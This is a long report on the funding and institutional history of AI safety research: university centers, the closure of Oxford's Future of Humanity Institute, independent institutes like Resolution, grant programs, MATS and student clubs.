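| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, MIT and Harvard | 2017 | A group of five donors with two existing centers | The five donors, $27 million | Existing centers at each university | Ended; both hosts remain open |
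| AI Now Institute, New York University | 2017 | Kate Crawford, Meredith Whittaker | Several foundations and companies | Ties to several schools | Independent nonprofit |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | 2019 | Jason Matheny | Open Philanthropy, $55 million | School of foreign service | Open |
| New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, Binghamton | 2026 | Tom Secunda and other donors, with New York State | Donors led by Secunda, $30 million | Headquarters at Binghamton, researchers across the state | Launched November 2026 under interim co-directors |

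### New York's center and its state partner

The newest center in the table, at Binghamton University, has a third partner, the state government. In January 2026 New York announced a $30 million gift from a group of donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg. The State University of New York (SUNY), the public system that includes Binghamton, also promised $25 million, according to its *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026). The gift pays for leadership, researchers and their work, while the public money is for a building and equipment, according to Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

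The private money was more certain than the state money. In its answers, the university still called the state's $25 million "proposed" and said the center would use temporary quarters while it sought state funding for a permanent building. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reported that the state was also contributing to running costs by the November launch.

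The state's most unusual contribution is computing power. The center can use Empire AI, a shared supercomputing project for New York's universities, with machines at the University at Buffalo. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Declares NY Will Lead the Nation in AI Science* (2026) puts the project's value at $500 million, but that figure covers research in many subjects and is not the center's budget. The Simons Foundation, a private funder, donated the first computing power and expert staff, according to SUNY. Few academic groups can afford the computing needed to run large models repeatedly and study how they fail. Computing power does not give researchers access to a company's unreleased models, so some of the center's tests will probably depend on companies' cooperation or on new legal powers.

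The plan for the center's leadership changed between January and November. The center was first going to search nationally for a director and faculty who would come to Binghamton. At the launch, Governor Kathy Hochul instead named two interim co-directors from elsewhere: Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who runs research at Columbia (Keswani, 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director*). More than 80 scientists are to take part while staying at their own institutions. This gives the center well-known leaders and a large group of experts much faster than ordinary hiring could. But for now it is closer to a statewide network with an office in Binghamton than to a center like Russell's, and both co-directors already have demanding jobs.

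A partnership with a state also depends on elected officials. Legislators can decline to pay for a building, and a later governor may have other priorities. The state can also attach conditions unrelated to AI. As part of the capital funding, Binghamton agreed to display the SUNY name and logo more consistently in its branding, which a private donor would have had little reason to request.

The state also has a use for the research. From January 2027, developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to New York within 72 hours. A new state office will administer these rules, and the center will work with it at the state's request. Researchers might therefore see their methods used in regulation within months, whereas CSER and CFI have to persuade governments to listen. But the center may find it awkward to tell the state that its rules are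 not working.

New York calls the center independent, and in her speeches Hochul mostly uses the word to mean independent of AI companies. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said at the launch. The center is less separate from its founders. The scientists are assembling at the governor's direction, and Empire AI's *Governance* lists Secunda as chairman of the board, so the main donor also oversees the computers that the center needs. The January announcement also called it the first independent AI research center at any American public university. Russell's center had by then been open for more than nine years at Berkeley, which is also a public university, so the claim relies on a narrow meaning of "independent".

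Pipe Dream, Binghamton's student newspaper, reported that some students thought the university should first attend to more ordinary matters, such as campus dining. The university also had to explain that it was not building a data center.

### Why some centers lasted

None of the launch gifts in the table was an endowment, which the university would invest, spending only part of the return each year. An endowment would seem to be the safest start, but one likely reason donors didn't choose it is the size of the gift required. At a payout of 4 percent a year, CFI would have needed £25 million to replace its £1 million a year from Leverhulme, and CSET would have needed $275 million to match its initial $11 million a year. Secunda's group gave $30 million, which would yield only $1.2 million a year as an endowment. Donors who expect dangerous AI within a few decades also have little reason to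 save most of their money for later centuries.

The practical choice has therefore been between longer and shorter grants. CFI's ten-year Leverhulme grant gave it time to build things that could continue after the money ended. That grant should be running out at about this time, and the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists CFI lecturers and a director for its master's program as well as researchers. CSER's early three-year project left much less time before the next application. Still, CSER is older than CFI and remains open, so short grants make a center harder to run but don't necessarily close it.

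Having a professor as director seems to help, mainly because the center does not have to raise money for the director's salary. Price's chair allowed him to run a Templeton project and help found CFI without depending on either for his job. Russell has led the Berkeley center since it opened. CSER's later trouble with a grant-funded directorship also suggests that a professorship helps, although Connelly left for a promotion, and a professor with a permanent chair might have done the same. A chair is not essential, however. CSET had a large grant and a staff in place when Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and it carried on. A chair can also pass to someone with no interest in the center.

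The number of funders matters less than whether their money runs out at the same time. The MIT and Harvard initiative had five donors, but they had all paid into one fund for one program, and it ended. CSER has relied on individuals, Templeton, the Newton Trust, the Future of Life Institute and now a public agency, with grants that started in different years. Losing one funder was therefore unlikely to close the center, but staff had to keep applying for grants and accept short contracts. Berkeley and Georgetown avoided much of that work by relying heavily on one very rich funder, Open Philanthropy. Their arrangement has lasted so far because Open Philanthropy kept funding them, which is little evidence of how either would cope if it stopped.

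Teaching may free centers from this dependence. In its 2024 job notice, CSER said that making the directorship permanent would depend on the success of its new master's degree in global risk and resilience. A popular degree brings in fees every year and gives the university its own reason to keep the staff. But teaching also takes time that donors meant for research, and CSER would have to recruit enough students each year to sustain the income.

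## The Future of Humanity Institute and why institutes leave universities

When Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024, a large part of its biggest grant was still unspent. The institute had started in 2005 with enough money for three years, but it lasted almost nineteen and grew to about 40 staff. By the end, its main donor had funded far more research than the university would let the institute hire people to do, so it failed for a different reason than a center that cannot win renewal.

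### James Martin's gift and the institute's two homes

In the early 2000s, Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. He learned through a colleague that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) reports that Bostrom made his case to the university's development office and, according to institute lore, sat next to Martin at a dinner for major donors. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's institute.

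Martin also argued for the institute whenever he visited Oxford, and Sandberg writes that his role "cannot be overstated". His money came through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which connects research groups across the university's faculties. The institute's job within the school was to look for long-term issues while other groups studied narrower ones. The school's director, Ian Goldin, wanted researchers to explain how their work could change the world, and the school would pay to take useful findings to governments. This suited the institute better than the usual academic emphasis on journal articles.

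However, the institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy for appointments and contracts. It developed alongside the faculty's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and shared its offices. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed work that other academics could recognize. In its first years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on some less relevant projects to pay the bills.

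Bostrom tried to shield his staff from the rest of university life. They did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. In a 2018 poem that Sandberg reproduces, Bostrom complained of Oxford's thousand rules but also described "spaces and hiding places" there where fragile weeds could bloom. An institute of four people could avoid notice more easily than one of forty. Because the institute's researchers taught little, the faculty would also lose few courses or student fees if it closed.

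### Where the money came from

Sandberg lists the main sources of money, which changed completely after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, future technology program | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, an insurer | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
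| Open Philanthropy, first grant | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy, second grant | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The first four amounts add up to about £4.2 million. The Martin School gave about 60 percent of that, and Amlin and private donors gave about 20 percent each. Open Philanthropy's two grants total £14.9 million, more than three and a half times as much. The earlier money averages about £380,000 a year over the eleven years to 2016. The 2018 grant alone would have lasted 35 years at that rate.

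This comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because it leaves out several research grants. The institute's researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded €2 million for a project on decisions under extreme uncertainty. Those two grants bring the earlier total to roughly £7 million, still less than half of what Open Philanthropy gave.

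The new money also came with fewer conditions. Amlin had wanted help with a problem in its own industry: insurers share the same few mathematical models of catastrophes, so an error in one model could hurt them all at once. The work led to a scoring system for such risks in 2015. Sandberg considers it useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute. The institute used Open Philanthropy's unrestricted funding to expand in several directions, and staff could start their own subgroups. In 2018 the institute opened a program that gave young researchers two years to develop their ideas, and it began to fund doctoral students from across the university.

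Just before the pandemic, staff were squeezing desks into every available space. Ough writes that the institute had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Oxford's philosophers were therefore responsible for research in subjects that most of them did not study.

### Why the money did not become staff

Oxford's administrators had to approve each post and issue each contract, even when a donor paid the salaries. Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million was the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received, and the faculty had too few administrators to hire as fast as the money allowed. Sandberg blames this shortage, and the hiring freezes that followed, for the unspent part of the grant.

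The institute's hiring policy added to the faculty's work. Bostrom joked that a philosophy faculty expects to hire somebody to teach ancient philosophy and then replace that person 40 years later. The institute instead offered contracts of two or three years, because Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, and extended only about 30 percent of them. If all 40 people at its peak had been on first contracts of two and a half years, about 16 contracts would have ended each year and 11 of those people would have left, so the faculty would have had to make 11 appointments a year to keep the institute the same size. The real number was probably lower, since several senior researchers stayed for a decade or more.

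Small transactions were slow too. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, the institute's staff still had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. They called this amount of work "the Oxford". During the pandemic, the researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a forecasting project to warn the world of a possible second wave of COVID-19. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the expansion never happened. Ough reports that accepting the grant proved too difficult, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers.

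The freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. Administrators sometimes relaxed it after negotiation, but by June 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size. When its head of operations left that month, the faculty lent it an administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

The institute also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. That is understandable, since universities usually try to keep donors out of decisions about how they run their departments. A large gift can get a donor a hearing, but here it may have made the institute look like a donor's project that happened to be at Oxford.

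### Competing explanations for the closure

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg more bluntly describes a "gradual suffocation" and complains about pressure to conform. Senior researchers from other disciplines were nearly impossible to appoint, and the demand for a conventional academic record sometimes kept out people from under-represented groups. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

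The university's complaints about the institute were mostly minor. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and traveled without risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. None of these complaints would close a research center by itself, but together they gave the institute a bad reputation among the people whose help it needed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the institute before helping to start the Cambridge center on existential risk, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

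Some of the best evidence for this view comes from people at the institute who admired it and wanted it to survive. Sandberg admits that it did not put enough effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. The head of its program for young researchers resigned in August 2021 with a letter praising Bostrom's intellectual leadership but arguing that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Somebody passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom said this set the institute back administratively by about a year.

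Oxford has said very little about why it closed the institute. In its statement to Ough, it said that it regularly considers the best structures for research and decided on the closure after doing so. Bostrom reported that the university gave him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. This is surprisingly close to Sandberg's account. Both accounts hold that the faculty's administration could not or would not handle the institute, but they differ on whose fault that was.

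Another explanation is the institute's reputation. In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, was about to publicize a 1996 email in which Bostrom had told a mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He had also spelled out a racial slur when describing how others would hear the claim. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology that called it "disgusting". Torres and other critics saw both documents as evidence that longtermism had roots in eugenics, and some of the institute's own staff disapproved of the apology. The institute had also shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism since 2021. In late 2022, the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had been planning large gifts to longtermist causes, had embarrassed people associated with the movement.

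Neither the email nor Bankman-Fried's fraud can have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email resurfaced. Either could have influenced the faculty's decision in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, but the direct evidence is against it. The university investigated Bostrom and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. When he later asked whether the email had contributed to the closure, the university said it had not. This assurance comes from Bostrom, although Oxford has not contradicted him, and an institution would have reasons to give it even if some of the people deciding felt otherwise.

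The email did harm the institute in a more practical way. Oxford suspended Bostrom during the investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When staff asked about the institute's future, the university would discuss it only with its director, so they lost more than half a year in which they might have negotiated a rescue.

It is still unclear why the freeze began or who ordered it. Sandberg and the closing statement attribute it to the faculty, while Ough writes that the university froze hiring. Every former staff member he interviewed believed that the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute, but none of them had made the decision, and the head of the faculty declined to comment. An overworked office can cause the same delays as a hostile one, and letters or minutes from 2020 might show which it was.

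The Global Priorities Institute is a partial comparison because it was also part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, studied similarly large questions and had offices in the same building as the effective altruist nonprofits. It was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024, after the Future of Humanity Institute had closed. He describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand. So the faculty's rules did not make such an institute impossible, and links to effective altruism were not enough to close one immediately. Most likely, the Future of Humanity Institute outgrew a small department without maintaining the relationship, and the scandals then made the broken relationship harder to repair. At a farewell gathering, the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the institute's senior researchers, called its closure "overdetermined".

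### The team that left in time

The institute's leaders considered several ways out. One was for Bostrom to keep charge of research while a chief executive took over management. They also talked about joining one of Oxford's colleges, which have some independence from the central university, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. They discussed leaving Oxford altogether, but staff were reluctant to give up a connection they valued. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

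One team, the Governance of AI Program, did leave the university. Allan Dafoe had joined the institute in 2017 to set up the program, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI even if its technical safety problems were solved. It became the institute's largest team, and in 2021 it became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has since had great success. That is the parent institute's explanation, and the team may have had other reasons. But the timing fits, because its employer had stopped hiring and a team that wanted to grow would have had little reason to stay.

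The Centre for the Governance of AI has outlived the institute it came from, which suggests that leaving was the better choice for that team. It left with advantages a new nonprofit would lack, including four years of work published under Oxford's name and a staff used to working together. AI Now, which studies AI's social effects and started at New York University, later made the same move. Its concerns were far from Bostrom's, so independence does not appeal only to people who worry about extinction.

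### Institutes that started outside

Some prominent researchers now start independent institutes without first housing them at a university. In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and one of the most cited scientists in AI, launched LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit. According to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Launches Nonprofit to Develop Safe AI*, it had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Its backers included Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, who had both also supported the Cambridge center. At least three more such institutes followed in 2026.

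The largest is Resolution, which started in June under the name Sequent. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, came from the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet had already left a tenured post in mathematics to run research at a small nonprofit. In its launch post, Resolution argued that AI companies mostly test their systems and patch the failures they find. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, Resolution wants theoretical reasons to expect that the system will behave well in untested situations. It plans to use AI heavily in its research and to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which would make it one to two times the size of the Oxford institute at its peak.

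In July Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $160 million. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive calling this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". It is about nine times the total of the funder's three grants to Russell's center at Berkeley. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. $52 million of it depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. That condition guards against what happened at Oxford, where the institute received money but could not bring in staff.

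The Mathematical AI Safety Institute belongs to no university but has kept more of the habits of academic life. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, co-founded it in September and is its scientific director. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes plans for seminars, working groups and guest lectures, like a mathematics department's. The first full semester starts in January 2027 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors there for a semester, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving.

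The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, models its work on cryptography. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI to start it. RESI explains on its website that early codes were repeatedly broken and patched until researchers defined security exactly and built systems that met those definitions under stated assumptions. The founders want to do the same for AI. Cryptography is a slightly awkward argument for leaving academia, since Goldwasser was a university researcher in the 1980s when she helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. The founders answer that time is short and that gathering the right people in one place with AI tools will make this work much faster.

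### What researchers gain and lose by leaving

Speed is the most obvious gain. A nonprofit's director can accept a grant, offer a job and hire engineers without asking a faculty that has other priorities. It can also pay more. Resolution promises salaries well above academic norms, though it will not match the company shares that leading AI firms offer. Size may also help an institute get access to AI models. Companies may share their strongest unreleased models only with outsiders who have good security, which Resolution expects one large organization to afford more easily than many small ones.

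Researchers outside a university can also publish when they like. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute will put out lecture notes and blog posts when peer review would take too long. Publishing before peer review is less risky in mathematics than in most subjects, because any competent reader, and increasingly a computer, can check a proof. But a correct proof about a simplified model may reveal little about a real AI system, and Resolution's founders concede that even their formal proofs will need to be tested by experiment. Outside reviewers are most useful for judging whether a definition of "safe" captures what people care about.

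These institutes have also traded dependence on a university for dependence on funders. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, whereas the Oxford institute had several even in its poorest years. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies going public. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly so that they could say so loudly if they found alignment to be very hard. They hope to raise money from more sources later, and expect the OpenAI Foundation and people who profit from Anthropic's listing to become major donors to the field. A researcher who leaves a university may thus move closer to the AI industry. After winning his medal, Tsimerman took leave from Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI.

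Independent institutes still need administration. The donation page *Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI)* names the Edward Charles Foundation as the institute's host. New nonprofits often use an established charity to receive donations and keep the accounts. Such a host provides some of the services that Oxford's faculty did, but has no stake in what the researchers study or whom they hire. It also lacks the prestige of a famous university, though founders with a Turing Award or a Fields Medal need that less than Bostrom did in 2005.

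Most importantly, the new institutes still rely on universities for people. Most of the mathematicians who visit the Bay Area for a semester will have permanent jobs to return to, which makes it much easier for them to try an unfamiliar subject. Universities also train young researchers. The Oxford institute, despite its troubles, hired people early in their careers and paid for doctorates. Resolution does not plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and its founders worry that by recruiting experienced researchers, who are already scarce, they may reduce the opportunities for those starting out. They have asked for ideas about creating postdoc-like positions elsewhere, and part of their grant is set aside for other people's alignment research.

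## Grants, fellowships and student programs

A professor can accept a donor's money for research on AI risk without founding a center or changing jobs. The money usually comes as a grant to an existing lab, and the university's role is mostly administrative. Other money goes to students, and some of it never passes through a university.

### From a call for proposals to a lab

A funder normally begins by publishing a call for proposals that gives the topics, grant sizes and deadline. Some funders have outside experts judge the applications, a process called peer review, while others leave the decision to their own staff. Under Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), researchers first sent 300 words and could expect an answer within two weeks. If staff liked the idea, they asked for a plan and a budget, and a short video call was often the last step for a small grant. Staff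 review is quick and can favor ideas that would puzzle a panel, but it makes the grants depend on what a few people know. Open Philanthropy conceded that its list of 21 research areas was biased toward subjects familiar to its evaluators.

The university gets involved when the researcher applies. *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a University at Albany notice, tells faculty to fill in an internal form, after which the research office assigns an administrator to manage the application. Such an office checks the budget and signs the contract because the grant legally goes to the university, not the professor. It does not usually judge whether the subject is worth studying. Cash flow may be a concern, however. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, normally pays its Challenge Fund grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones, so the university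 has to cover the costs in the meantime.

| Route | What the university approves | What it usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to a professor's lab | Budget, overhead and contract | Rival proposals, reviews, and the researcher's talks with the funder |
| Doctoral fellowship | Admission, supervisor and thesis | How the funder chose the student |
| Summer program elsewhere | At most a leave of absence | The stipend, the mentor and the research |
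| Student group | Registration and use of rooms | Money that donors pay directly to organizers |

A doctoral fellowship supports a student more than a particular project. Open Philanthropy began one for AI students in 2018, and the Future of Life Institute later started another with money from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The institute's fellowship covers tuition and, in the United States, Britain and Canada, a stipend of $40,000 a year. Fellows still need a supervisor, but a lab can more easily take on a student who costs it nothing, even if the student's topic is unusual.

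Donors can also fund academics before they have a lab. The 2025 call offered start-up money to new faculty and to people still looking for a faculty job.

### The Future of Life Institute's 2015 round

The first formal call for academic research on AI safety followed the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015. Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and the institute offered about $6 million of it in a first round. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), a project could receive roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a center for AI policy up to $1.5 million. The institute wanted work too speculative or long-term for government agencies and companies. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science and the rest on policy, law, ethics, economics and education.

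Applicants sent a short proposal by March 1, and those who passed the first review had until May 17 to submit a full one. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals confidentially, and a panel decided the awards in late June. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that 37 teams won awards from a pool of nearly 300 applicants, or about one in eight.

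Musk capped his share of the grant round at $6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the funder added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. The Future of Life Institute announced a total of about $7 million, but its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the awards at $6.5 million. The reason for the difference is unclear.

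The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a policy center shared by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That was more than a fifth of the announced total. Grants also went to several established computer scientists, including Stuart Russell for work on how machines could learn what people value, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon for systems that explain their decisions, and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State for systems that detect unfamiliar situations and turn to humans for help. Other recipients studied legal liability, autonomous weapons and the economy, so the round covered subjects that now belong to AI ethics as well as AI safety.

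Some money went to nonprofits. MIRI won a grant for its work on aligning superintelligent systems. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, got $111,757 to train AI researchers. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) describes a smaller award of $49,310 that would help keep a part-time researcher employed for another year.

The institute likened its peer review to that of the major American science agencies, but a donor played an unusually large part in it. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, sat on the review panel. In a follow-up eighteen months later, Open Philanthropy wrote that he had argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first stage otherwise. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff also attended the final meeting, before it had finalized its own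 grant. It disclosed many personal ties to applicants, including that MIRI's director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. It still thought the panel had judged proposals on quality, without favoring mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community.

The grant money came through a fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The foundation dealt mostly with the universities' grants offices, while the institute dealt with the researchers. Some applicants were unsure whether they had to negotiate the institute's 15 percent limit on overhead with their universities themselves.

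Musk's money had to be paid out evenly, at $2 million a year. One-year projects would have left some of the later years' money unspent, so a member of Open Philanthropy's staff helped redesign about ten budgets. The researchers then received a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for them to plan and to get university approval for new hires.

Reviewers had suggested that proposals under $100,000 would do better. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew, possibly because the grants were now too small to justify the long application. Their withdrawal may partly explain why the round had relatively few projects on deep learning, the method behind today's most capable AI. Many funded projects cost about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Even so, by early 2017 the institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and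 87 workshops that grantees had organized or joined. These counts don't measure whether the grants changed anyone's research topic.

### Bigger budgets and one dominant funder

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about fifty times the total for the 2015 round.

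The funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave roughly $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's share was about 70 percent, by either its own figure or the bulletin's somewhat higher estimate. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 imply a share closer to 56 percent, mainly because Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, plan to spend much more. These shares are rough because the list counts some money twice and leaves out government grants and the safety research that AI companies do themselves.

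Coefficient Giving has also sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The $10 million grant for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute took 12 days from the first conversation. The funder reported that staff time was the main limit on its work, which partly explains why it prefers larger grants.

It is unclear how much of the total reaches universities, but the largest recent grants went elsewhere. Besides Resolution's $160 million, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical nonprofit, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. In *Project Tailwind* (2026), Coefficient Giving calls for people to found new organizations, and it particularly hopes to attract staff of AI companies.

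The calls open to academics are much smaller. The 2025 call had a planned budget of about $40 million, and nonprofits could also apply. The 2026 call on health and wellbeing that Arizona State University passed on to its faculty was worth $10 million to $30 million. It covered AI's risks and benefits for people in poorer countries, but not building new AI tools to treat particular health problems.

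Academics can also get funding from joint schemes. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, foundations and companies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, although the research may find fault with OpenAI's own models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

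The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, and physicists at Stanford who want to make training more predictable. Few of them would have fit into the field in 2015, when it was small. A shared fund can be less dependable than a single donor. The UK AI Security Institute first promised another round for the summer of 2026, but later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program that year was unlikely.

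Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, focuses on academic research. Its 2026 safety call, with a deadline in May, offered grants of up to $5 million over one to three years. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI* told faculty that overhead could not exceed 10 percent and that work only on policy or ethics did not qualify, so a philosopher or lawyer who could have applied to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 would have to look elsewhere for funding. The foundation also joined a call worth about $10 million for research on how large numbers of AI systems behave together. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* says grantees cannot use that money for lobbying.

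### From Stanford to MATS

Faculty and students started the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in 2020. It supported research on threats to civilization and offered summer fellowships. In the winter of 2021–22 it helped start MATS, a program that paired aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. MATS is now an independent nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Stanford no longer lends it a name or has a say in what it teaches, though some early participants still call it "SERI MATS". In 2024 MATS thanked Open Philanthropy and a separate fund that gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, along with several smaller donors.

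MATS's summer 2026 program lasted 12 weeks and offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. Mentors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits. Fellows can apply afterward for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and about 80 percent of recent applicants got one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. A fellow can therefore spend more than a year in research training, longer than many master's degrees, without enrolling at a university.

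MATS made offers to about 120 of the about 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026. Transformer reported that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years. MATS used a language model to screen out weak applications and score the rest. On the track for experimental work, research skill made up 50 percent of the score, technical skill 35 percent and soft skills 15 percent. Mentors then ranked the remaining applicants.

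Universities still supply many of the people. In the 2024 survey, 40 percent of respondents had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 40 percent a master's and 20 percent a doctorate. One doctoral student said that leaving temporarily for unrelated work had slightly hurt their relationship with their supervisor. Another planned to pause a doctorate to join Anthropic.

MATS has advertised that 80 percent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that more than 200 are at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and various research institutes. It also takes credit for start-ups its alumni co-founded, including Apollo Research.

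These figures come from the program itself, which uses them to attract applicants and donors. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents worked on alignment, but only 72 people replied, 46 percent of those eligible. The share among everyone eligible could be anywhere from about 36 percent, if none of the others worked on alignment, to about 90 percent, if all of them did. Nor can alumni be counted as working on alignment based on their employer alone. Two early alumni were on Anthropic's pretraining team, which builds the company's models, and described their work as advancing AI capabilities. MATS disclosed this, and in its 2026 analysis of a newer survey it warned that the replies came mostly from engaged and successful alumni.

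The surveys also cannot show what would have happened without MATS. MATS accepts one applicant in eighteen, so it will choose many people who would have done well anyway. Because it ranks its applicants and keeps a waiting list, it could compare the lowest-ranked applicants it admitted with the highest-ranked ones it turned away. In the newer survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their skills, but 30 credited it with strengthening their résumés.

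### Student groups

Many students first learn about AI risk in a student club. AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other universities typically run a reading course of about eight weeks, on topics such as reward hacking and how to study a model's internal workings. Some groups add programming exercises or small research projects. Open Philanthropy has helped fund university groups, including stipends for student organizers.

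Critics say such groups recruit more than they teach. One critic was a former organizer in effective altruism, whose university groups were a model for the AI safety clubs. The organizer objected to how donors funded the groups and argued that intense retreats steered newcomers toward AI risk, when the groups should have taught them to compare causes for themselves. Another member, who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, found this steering troubling. The center's workshops had used a similarly intense atmosphere to open people to new ideas, but the member said they taught ways of thinking and did not press AI risk on anyone.

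Organizers reply that few departments taught AI safety until recently, so a reading group was often the only place to learn about it. Some effective altruists also proposed running AI safety groups separately from effective altruism groups. Students would then know a club's purpose from its name, but another participant in the debate pointed out that each group might hear a narrower range of opinion.

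According to Transformer, some language-processing researchers are frustrated that eager newcomers to interpretability tend to reinvent existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream academic venues. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wryly explained why professors take them on anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

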